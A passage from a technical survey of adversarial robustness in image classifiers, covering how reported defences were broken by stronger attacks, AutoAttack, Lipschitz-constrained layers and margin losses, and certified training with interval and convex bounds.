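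One of the thirteen was a different kind of margin method. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to map each image to features close to a fixed centre for its class. Their loss, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, grows with the distance from the features to the correct centre, and the network chooses the class with the nearest centre. The centres are as far apart as possible, so the classes are well separated in feature space. This does not imply a large input margin, since a small change to the image may move its features a long way.

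The usual attack on this network was weak for a numerical reason. If p_i is the probability that the network assigns to class i, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y) ∇f_y + Σ p_i ∇f_i, summed over the wrong classes

Tramèr and colleagues found that the network's highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. The wrong classes then have probabilities of about e^(−200), or 10^(−87), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Both terms therefore become zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered the network's accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then stopped using cross-entropy and attacked the decision rule by moving the features towards the centre of each wrong class in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. Pang and colleagues had described their tests as adaptive,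 but Tramèr and colleagues did not consider them adaptive.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the GAIRAT network and strengthened the attack by multiplying the network's scores by 10 before computing the attack's loss. This lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from about 54% to 43.89%. They attribute the effect to stronger gradients. The formula above suggests that larger scores also help by concentrating the sum on the strongest rival, so the attack pushes towards one wrong class instead of a blend of several. Adding more PGD steps had barely changed GAIRAT's accuracy, so a test that varied only the number of steps would have missed the weakness.

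The number of steps does matter in other cases. Tramèr and colleagues also studied a defence that uses an ensemble of networks, which had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at ε = 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three repetitions from different starting points reduced it to 7%. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original then reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

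An image should count as robust only if every attack tried on it fails. If two attacks each fail on 60% of the images but both fail on only 45%, the attacked accuracy is 45%. An attack can also be checked by running it at a very large radius. At ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treated a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that radius as a sign that the attack was failing.

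### AutoAttack as a minimum

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and results from different papers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore combined four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls.
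- The same procedure on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the scores but no gradients, with 5,000 tries per image.

In its basic form, the scale-free loss is

−(f_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

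If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is −6/9, or about −0.67. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this loss unchanged but would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also describes PGD with cross-entropy as unstable and proposes another attack that is insensitive to scale.

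Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. The variety of attacks in AutoAttack was essential. On one network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 89.48%, while the scale-free attack reduced it to 0.00%.

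Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It searches a limited number of times and does not adapt to the defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 networks, therefore lists the best known accuracy for each network beside its AutoAttack result.

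### What happened to the reported figures

The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracies first reported with later results. The networks in the last three rows were trained with plain or extended adversarial training. TRADES adds a separate penalty for instability to the ordinary loss, and the network in the last row was also trained on 500,000 extra images without human labels.

| Training | Norm and radius | First reported | Later result | Later attack |
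|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.18% | 41.44% | AutoAttack |
| MMA | ℓ2, 0.5 | 66.18% | 66.09% | AutoAttack |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 31.4% | under 0.5% | Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the centres |
| GAIRAT, 20-step PGD | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 53.76% | 43.89% | Scores multiplied by 10 |
| GAIRAT, PGD with restarts | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50.32% | 43.27% | Scores multiplied by 10 |
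| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.04% | AutoAttack |
| TRADES | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 56.43% | 53.08% | AutoAttack |
| Adversarial training with extra images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 62.5% | 59.53% | AutoAttack |

Croce and Hein list 31.4% as the reported figure for the centre loss. They also tested a second network from Pang and colleagues, whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 55.0% to 43.48%. Its clean accuracy was 80.89%, compared with 93.52% for the first network, which suggests that it combined the centre loss with adversarial training. If so, the remaining robustness probably came from the adversarial training.

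MMA training fared much better. It lost 5.74 points in ℓ∞, slightly more than the 4 to 5 points that several adversarially trained networks lost in the same evaluation, and almost nothing in ℓ2. Still, the ℓ∞ result removes its apparent advantage over adversarial training. Ding and colleagues had measured 47.18% for MMA and 46.47% for their own adversarially trained network at 8/255, but under AutoAttack, MMA is 2.6 points below the network of Mądry and colleagues. Most of the drop came from aiming at particular wrong classes. The scale-free attack reduced accuracy to 50.26% without a target class and to 41.74% with one. The original evaluation used 320 attacks, but they were very similar to one another.

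GAIRAT also lost its lead. Its accuracy of 43.27% is below the 46.08% that Zhang and colleagues had measured for ordinary adversarial training, which was least accurate when the scores were unscaled. GAIRAT's true accuracy may be even lower. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) confirmed that enlarging the scores tends to lower the accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL, a related reweighting method, but showed that stronger attacks exist. Zhang and colleagues also reported a variant that reached 59.64% under AutoAttack. It was trained with a second type of attack and the same extra images as the network in the last row of the table. The network without reweighting reached 59.53%, so reweighting and the second attack together added about 0.1 percentage points.

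### A 2026 margin loss without an adversarial test

Papers that propose newer margin losses do not always test them against these attacks. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) adds two terms to cross-entropy. The first, max(0, 1 − output margin)², penalises output margins below 1. The second penalises differences between the network's probabilities on an image and on a slightly noisy or blurred copy.

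Khazem proves that a network's answer cannot change within a radius of the output margin divided by L, where L bounds how fast the score gaps can change near the image. The theorem is correct, but the training only estimates this sensitivity, without bounding it, by averaging over ten random noise samples per image. An average over random directions can be far below the worst case. On CIFAR-100, the average output margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64 and the estimated sensitivity fell from 4.87 to 3.52. The paper gives the same two margins for two architectures, so at least one pair may be mislabeled.

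The paper reports no adversarial attack. Its "robust" accuracy is accuracy on images with common kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and weather effects. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this rose from 39.92% to 43.48%, and clean accuracy rose from 87.63% to 91.10%. Some of the gain might come from the noise and blur used in training, but in a separate breakdown the network still gained 1.1 points on the other kinds of damage. Khazem says the method does not target adversarial robustness and provides no certificate. The results are useful evidence about accidental damage, but they do not show whether the input margin grew.

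### What a surviving figure means

The 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues means that on the other 55.96% of the images, the network was already wrong or AutoAttack found a successful change. Successful changes may still exist for the 44.04%. Confidence that few do comes from the variety of attacks that have failed, and a new attack could reduce it. In the MMA results, one network's figure held up in ℓ2, while another network trained by the same method lost several points in ℓ∞.

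Certificates limit how much a stronger attack can lower a network's measured robust accuracy. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's evaluation had been trained so that its robustness could be proved. At ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and a verifier had already proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so a stronger attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.64 percentage points.

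## Training networks with a known limit on sensitivity

Certificates take the least computation for networks whose scores cannot change quickly as the input changes. If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, a single run on a photograph gives the output margin, and a short formula converts that margin into a certified radius without an attack or a verifier. The hard parts are building layers with a small known constant and finding a loss that makes the output margins large relative to that constant.

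### From the output margin to a radius

Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2. A change δ to the input then moves the whole list of scores by an ℓ2 distance of at most L‖δ‖. To change the answer, an attacker must close the gap between the correct class and some rival. If the correct score falls by a and the rival's rises by b, then a² + b² can be at most L²‖δ‖². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2 L‖δ‖. The output margin cannot fall by more than this, so the answer cannot change within

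certified radius = output margin / (√2 L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave this proof. For ℓ∞, with L also measured in ℓ∞, the factor √2 becomes 2.

If a network has L = 1 and its output margin on a photograph is 0.45, the certified radius is 0.45/1.414, or 0.318. The photograph is therefore certified at 72/255 (0.282) but not at 108/255 (0.424), which would require a margin of 0.599.

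The factor √2 covers the worst case and is sometimes larger than necessary. If the last layer is linear, with one weight vector per class, the length of the difference between two classes' weight vectors limits how fast the gap between their scores can change. For vectors of length 1 at right angles, this length is √2, as in the formula. If the angle is 60 degrees, the length is 1, and the radius against the other class rises from 0.318 to 0.45. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this finer version in their experiments.

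### Why training has to control the constant

Dividing the output margin by L removes its arbitrary scale, so rescaling an ordinary network's scores after training cannot enlarge its certificates. The weights keep growing after the network fits its data, and L can grow with them.

Finding L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. An upper limit is easy to compute, because the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, that constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU and most other activation functions have a constant of 1.

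The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants amounts to assuming that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

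Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap between the product and the true constant on a small network for 28 × 28 images. After ordinary training, the product was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. They based the estimate on the steepest slope they could find, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller. The median certified radius was 0.012, although an attack typically needed a change of 0.97. After training that took the product into account, the product was only 1.42 times the estimate, and the median certified radius was 1.02. Controlling the product during training made the network smoother and this easily computed bound nearly accurate.

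### Penalising weights that stretch

The simplest way to control the constant is to add a penalty to the loss. In 2017, Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which penalise each weight matrix W by

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the squared norm is the sum of all squared entries. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, meaning that multiplying by W never changes a vector's length. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1. A chain of such matrices also has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of the layers' constants is no longer loose for the linear part of the network.

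Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on the penalty alone works very well. With β and the step size both at ½, each step changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But during training, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrections after each update. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, with no guarantee of how close. Small excesses multiply across layers, so 50 layers with a constant of 1.05 each have a product of about 11.5.

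Other parts of the network can also undo the penalty's effect. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature, has its own Lipschitz constant, which Parseval training ignores. Tsuzuku and colleagues included it in their bound. On photographs of house numbers, they certified a radius of at least 0.029 for more than half of the test images with their own method, but could not do so for a Parseval network.

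### Layers that cannot exceed the limit

Parameterising the weight matrix removes the competition between the penalty and the classification loss. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, computed from θ by a formula that keeps all singular values of W at or below 1. Every value of θ gives a valid layer, so any ordinary optimiser can train θ.

The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL), which Prach and Lampert proposed in 2022, divides each column of θ by a suitable number:

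W = θ D^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and D_ii = Σ_j |(θᵀθ)_ij|

The entry (θᵀθ)_ij is the inner product of columns i and j. If θ has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the row sums of θᵀθ are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, so the layer divides the first column by √2 and the second by √3. This changes the singular values from 1.62 and 0.62 to 1 and 0.41.

The limit holds because each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Since the matrix is symmetric, uᵀ(D − θᵀθ)u is therefore never negative, so ‖θu‖² is at most uᵀDu for every vector u. Setting u = D^(−1/2)v gives ‖Wv‖² ≤ ‖v‖². The drawback is that W can shrink some vectors, as in the example, where it shrinks one direction to 0.41 of its length. If the columns of θ are at right angles, W is exactly orthogonal and shrinks nothing. Hu and colleagues report that AOL and similar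 layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer is exactly orthogonal from the start. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compute W from a matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This is a reflection that reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and does not change vectors at right angles to that space. If V is the single column (1, 2), then W turns (1, 0) into (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1) into (−0.8, −0.6). Both results have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. V must not be square, because W would then be −I whatever the entries of V, and training V would have no effect. A single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, it cannot rotate the plane by 90 degrees, though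 two reflections in a row can.

The table compares these with three other constructions, using the formulas that Brau and colleagues collected. A stands for θ − θᵀ, and D is the same diagonal matrix as in AOL.

| Layer | Formula | Effect on lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | W = exp(A) | Preserves them |
| Cayley | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Preserves them |
| BRO | W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Preserves them |
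| AOL | W = θ D^(−1/2) | Preserves or reduces them |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ max(0, θᵀx + b) | Preserves or reduces distances between inputs |

The exponential and Cayley layers rely on A being skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. In two dimensions, such a matrix has zeros on the diagonal and t and −t elsewhere, and its exponential rotates the plane by the angle t. The SLL layer includes its own activation function and adds the result to its input, as residual networks do. For a single-number input with θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2 max(0, x), which is −|x|. The slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs.

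SLL covers residual blocks with one inner layer. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) extended it to blocks with several inner layers in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*. They express the limit on the whole block as a condition on one large matrix, then choose a parameterisation that always satisfies it. The inner layers therefore don't each need a Lipschitz constant of 1, which gives the block more freedom. They compared their method with SLL on 121 tabular data sets.

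Image networks need one more step, because most of their layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across the picture. Limiting the kernel's length to 1 does not limit the layer's sensitivity to 1. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but it multiplies every value on a strip of uniform grey by 1.4. Cayley and BRO layers therefore use a Fourier transform, which splits the picture into spatial frequencies without changing its length. A convolution that wraps around the picture's edges acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the channel values there by a small matrix. Making each of those matrices orthogonal makes the whole convolution orthogonal. The transforms slow down training. Exponential convolutions cut off an infinite series, which can leave the constant slightly above 1.

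### LipNeXt and optimisation on orthogonal matrices

In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues start with orthogonal weight matrices and, instead of using a penalty or a formula for W, change the optimiser so that every update keeps them orthogonal. This is called optimisation on a manifold because the orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices.

An ordinary gradient step leaves this surface. In two dimensions, starting from the identity matrix, a step of 0.1 in the direction of a rotation gives the matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1), which lengthens every vector by 0.5%. Multiplying a vector by this matrix 1,000 times would make it about 145 times as long.

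The manifold update has two stages. If G is the ordinary gradient, the first stage removes the part of it that points off the surface:

g = G − W(WᵀG + GᵀW)/2

The second stage moves along the surface with a step size η:

W ← W exp(−η Wᵀg)

Since Wᵀg is skew-symmetric, its exponential is a rotation, and an orthogonal matrix times a rotation is still orthogonal. In the example, the update rotates the plane by 0.1 radians and leaves all lengths unchanged.

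Matrix exponentials are slow to compute, but the updates in large networks are small, so the first few terms of the power series are enough. For the smallest updates, Hu and colleagues replace exp(A) with I + A + A²/2. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, this approximation lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. They add more terms for larger updates and compute the full exponential for the largest. To stop the errors from accumulating, they replace each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data.

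LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that stabilises training by periodically averaging the current weights with earlier ones. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (the average of I and −I, for instance, is zero), so LipNeXt adds up the recent updates, returns to the earlier weights and applies half the total as a rotation.

Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It moves information between neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one pixel up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a convolution that acts on one channel and wraps around the edges preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift with a possible change of sign. The theorem holds for kernels much smaller than the picture, as in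 practice, but it needs a limit on kernel size that they do not state. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length.

One LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

X contains the channel values at every position, and p is a learned signal that marks the position. R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, S is the shift, b is a constant and σ is the activation function. R lets each block shift a different combination of channels. By default, a sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions and the other three quarters stay in place. Removing the shift reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, because Rᵀ and R then cancel and the block handles every position separately. Shifting every channel reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 79.0%, perhaps because no channel then preserves the original position.

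Adding p or b does not change the distance between two inputs, and none of the other operations can increase it. After the last block, the network reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values, which cannot increase distances either. Hu and colleagues built versions with one and two billion parameters from these parts.

### Activations that preserve length

ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it often shrinks it because all negative numbers give the same output. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights in the next layer, but later layers cannot restore the lost distance if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If each ReLU layer halves the squared length of a small change, only about 3% of its length remains after ten layers. The scores then respond much less to the input than the limit allows, and the output margins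 are small.

The absolute value is a simple example of the problem. It never changes faster than its input, and a ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But the layer that turns x into (x, −x) has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and so does the layer that adds the two results. Scaling both layers down to a constant of 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope that the limit permits.

MaxMin, a common replacement, sorts the values in pairs, larger first, so that (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1). Reordering a vector's entries doesn't change its length, and a small change to the input changes the output by the same amount. In the example, the first layer gives (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. GroupSort does the same with larger groups.

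LipNeXt uses an even simpler function, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees, taking one absolute value and rotating back gives the same result as MaxMin. The network's orthogonal matrices can supply those rotations, so β-Abs with β = 0.5 can represent whatever MaxMin can. Hu and colleagues use β = 0.75, which gave slightly higher accuracy in their tests.

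ReLU is still usable in residual layers, as in the SLL example above, which used one to produce −|x| at full slope. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with the same limit, provided the inputs are bounded and the output is a single number. It is unknown whether this extends to networks with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

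### Losses that make the certificate large

A known constant makes the certificates correct, but they can still be close to zero. The loss must therefore reward large output margins.

The certified radii cannot all be large at once. Certified regions for different classes cannot overlap, so if two training pictures from different classes are a distance of 1 apart, their radii add up to at most 1. A larger radius for one picture can therefore mean a smaller radius for another, and the losses below differ mainly in how they balance the radii of different pictures. M denotes the output margin.

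The **hinge loss** is max(0, √2 L ε − M). It is zero once the image is certified at ε and rises linearly as M falls below √2 L ε.

**Lipschitz-margin training.** To train for a certified radius c, Tsuzuku and colleagues compute the product bound L at each training step, add √2 L c to the score of every wrong class and apply the usual cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(√2 L c − M)), which the network can lower by raising the margin M or lowering L. Doubling the scores doubles both M and L, so it now lowers the loss only on pictures already certified at c. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function.

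**Offset and temperature.** For networks with a fixed L, Prach and Lampert subtract an offset m from the correct score, divide all the scores by a temperature t, apply cross-entropy and multiply the result by t. A typical offset is √2 L ε. In the worked example, with two classes and ε = 108/255, the offset is 0.599. The loss is 0.770 at t = 1 and 0.259 at t = 0.25, and it approaches the hinge loss of 0.149 as t approaches zero. At a high temperature, all pictures influence training more equally, including those with large margins. Brau and colleagues report that a high temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

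GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest rival score plus √2 L ε. In the worked example, where the correct class scores 0.45 and its rival scores 0, the extra class scores 0.399 at ε = 72/255. This is below 0.45, so the picture is certified. At ε = 108/255 the extra class scores 0.599, so the picture is not certified. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs, with the true class as the target, so a picture that is classified correctly but not certified counts as an error.

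The EMMA loss adds a separate offset to each wrong class's score for each picture, so that training enforces the full radius mainly against the classes the picture is closest to being mistaken for, instead of equally against all classes. For example, a picture of a cat may be close to being classified as a dog but nowhere near being classified as a lorry. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with this loss.

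**Logit annealing.** Lai and colleagues developed this loss for BRONet, a network built from BRO layers. They were replacing an earlier loss that subtracts a multiple of M from the cross-entropy of every correctly classified picture. The subtracted term rewards further growth just as strongly when a margin is already large, and it does nothing for misclassified pictures. The new loss is

−T (1 − p)^β log p

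where p is the probability of the correct class after an offset of 2 and a temperature T of 0.75, and β is 5. In the worked example, p is 0.112 and the loss is 0.903. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks quickly as p rises, so pictures with comfortable margins soon stop influencing the training.

The losses are on different scales, so comparing their values reveals little about which pictures matter most. The table instead compares the pull of each loss, which is how much the loss falls per unit of extra margin. The middle column is the worked example. All rows assume two classes and L = 1, and the target radius for the first two losses is 108/255.

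| | M = 0.10 | M = 0.45 | M = 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Hinge: loss | 0.499 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Hinge: pull | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy with offset, t = 1: loss | 0.973 | 0.770 | 0.437 |
| Cross-entropy with offset, t = 1: pull | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Logit annealing: loss | 1.336 | 0.903 | 0.233 |
| Logit annealing: pull | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.57 |

The hinge loss has the same gradient for all pictures below the target margin, even badly misclassified ones, and zero gradient for those above it. Cross-entropy with an offset has its largest gradient at the smallest margins, but it continues to train on pictures that are certified well beyond the target. Logit annealing has its largest gradient near the decision boundary. Its large offset keeps the gradient from vanishing at a margin of 1.20, but at a margin of 2 the gradient's magnitude is only 0.07, compared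 with 0.20 for cross-entropy.

Lai and colleagues found the expected pattern on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier loss and 0.284 with logit annealing. The earlier loss also produced the most uneven radii. No training picture reached an output margin above 2, even with a greater reward for large margins, which supports the idea that such networks have a limited amount of margin to distribute across pictures. The strength of the annealing, β, seems to matter less than the explanation suggests, since varying it from 1 to 7 barely changed the accuracies.

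### Prototype classifiers

A Lipschitz limit can also transfer a certificate from one space to another. A prototype classifier stores one or more typical examples, called prototypes, for each class and assigns each input to the class of the nearest prototype. If an input is 1.0 away from the nearest correct prototype and 1.6 away from the nearest wrong one, moving it by r changes each distance by at most r. The predicted class therefore cannot change until r reaches half the difference between the two distances, or 0.3.

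Distances between raw pixels poorly reflect what a picture shows, so Khan and colleagues first pass the picture through a network and compare its features with those of the prototypes. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, a radius of 0.3 in feature space guarantees a radius of 0.3/L in pixel space, which would be 0.6 for L = 0.5.

However, Khan and colleagues' training does not guarantee that the feature network stays within the limit L. It adds random noise to each training picture and penalises the network if the features move by more than L times the size of the noise. L was set to 0.032, but at the end of training 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 exceeded it. On CIFAR-10, the average ratio of feature movement to noise size was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target, and the worst-case ratio must be at least that large. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness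 they measured as empirical, not certified. On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the average ℓ2 change that an attack needed to fool the prototype classifier, from 1.57 to 2.93, but on CIFAR-10 the figure stayed at 0.194. Building the feature network from constrained layers would guarantee the limit.

### Why standard attention does not fit

The standard transformer, the architecture behind most large language models and many image models, cannot use these certificates. It splits the input into pieces called tokens and combines them with a mechanism called attention, which computes a weighted average of all the tokens for each token. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged. As a result, no fixed number limits how fast the average can change as the input changes.

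Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, as an example with three tokens shows. Suppose the tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, and every learned weight is 1. To compute the output for the first token, x₁, attention gives token j a weight proportional to e^(x₁x_j). With x₁ = 0, all three weights are equal and the output is 0. Changing x₁ to 0.01 raises the weight of the 10 and lowers that of the −10, so the output becomes 0.67, which is 67 times the change in x₁. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, a very small change to x₁ is magnified about 6,667 times. The factor grows with the square of the tokens' size, so it has no upper limit.

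If the tokens stay within a fixed range, a finite constant exists, but it can be far too large for a useful certificate. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar problem. It divides each token by the spread of its values, so it can magnify changes without limit as the spread approaches zero.

Researchers have replaced these parts with versions whose sensitivity is limited. One version replaces the products between tokens with negative squared distances, giving a finite constant that grows with the number of tokens. LipsFormer replaces every component of the transformer, using the angle between tokens instead of their product and a normalisation that only subtracts the mean. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider the modified versions more useful for stabilising training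 than for certification. LipNeXt has the transformer's general layout but uses fixed shifts instead of attention, so the way it combines positions never depends on the picture.

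## Training on computed bounds of the worst case

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's scores can change anywhere. Certified training in ℓ∞ usually instead computes a bound on how far the correct class's lead could shrink inside the box of radius ε around each training image, and trains on that bound. The network can keep its ordinary layers and ReLUs, but training has to recompute the bound for every image at every step.

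### From a bound to a loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the score gaps g_i, where g_i is the correct class's score minus the score of wrong class i:

loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−g_i))

Raising any gap lowers the loss. If a calculation proves that each gap g_i is at least m_i everywhere in the box, then replacing each g_i with m_i gives an upper bound on the loss an attacker could cause there. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved this for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, and trained networks to minimise the bound.

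If every m_i is positive, the image is certified. For example, with two wrong classes and lower limits of 2 and 0.5, the loss is 0.555 and the image is certified. A loss below log 2 (about 0.693) always means the image is certified, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1, so every m_i must be positive. The loss is somewhat pessimistic even when every m_i is exact, because different wrong classes may come closest at different points of the box, but an attacker has to choose a single point.

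Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute these limits. It describes the interval for each number by a centre μ and a half-width r. A linear layer Wx + b changes them to

new centre = Wμ + b

new half-width = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

Take a two-class network whose output margin is f = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between −1 and 1. IBP gives:

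| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 to 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| f | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

The true minimum of f is 0.5. As x₁ + x₂ rises from 0 to 1, f falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and it stays there because the second ReLU then cancels any further growth of the first. IBP gets −0.5 by combining a first ReLU of 2, which needs x₁ + x₂ = 2, with a second ReLU of 0, which needs x₁ + x₂ to be at most 1. No input does both, but IBP stores only the two intervals, not the fact that both terms share an input. The network is robust on this box, but IBP cannot certify it. The IBP loss is 0.974, while the true worst loss is 0.474.

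### Methods that train on a true upper bound

**Convex relaxation.** Wong and Kolter's bound accounts for shared inputs. If a ReLU's input z can lie between a negative l and a positive u, the point (z, output) lies in a triangle where the output is at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Everything else in the network is linear, so finding the smallest score gap that these constraints allow is a linear program.

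Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would take far too long, but any feasible solution of a linear program's dual gives a valid lower bound. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual here has almost the same form as the backward pass that computes gradients, so one such pass yields a bound once l and u are known. For the line under each uncertain ReLU, they chose the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l).

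In the worked example, let s = x₁ + x₂. The first ReLU is at most 0.5s + 1 and the second is at least 0.25(s − 1), so f is at least 0.25 − 0.25s. Since s is at most 2, the lower bound on f is −0.25, which is better than IBP's −0.5 but still not a certificate. Changing the slope of the second ReLU's lower bound from 0.25 to 0.5, the best possible value, raises the bound on f to 0. The exact solution of the linear program is also 0, so even the full relaxation gives a bound below the true minimum of 0.5.

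On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's network had a clean accuracy of 98.20%, an accuracy of 95.89% under PGD and a certified accuracy of 94.18%. After ordinary training, the same architecture had an accuracy of only 18.32% under PGD. The method's weakness is that finding l and u for the hidden units requires a pass through the network for every input value and more for every uncertain ReLU.

**IBP.** Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, went back to plain intervals, which cost about as much as two runs of the network. Their loss is

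κ · (loss on the unaltered image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the IBP bounds)

with κ falling from 1 to, typically, ½. The second term is a true upper bound on the worst loss, but the weighted sum need not be, because the clean loss pulls it down. They had to raise ε gradually from zero for the training to work.

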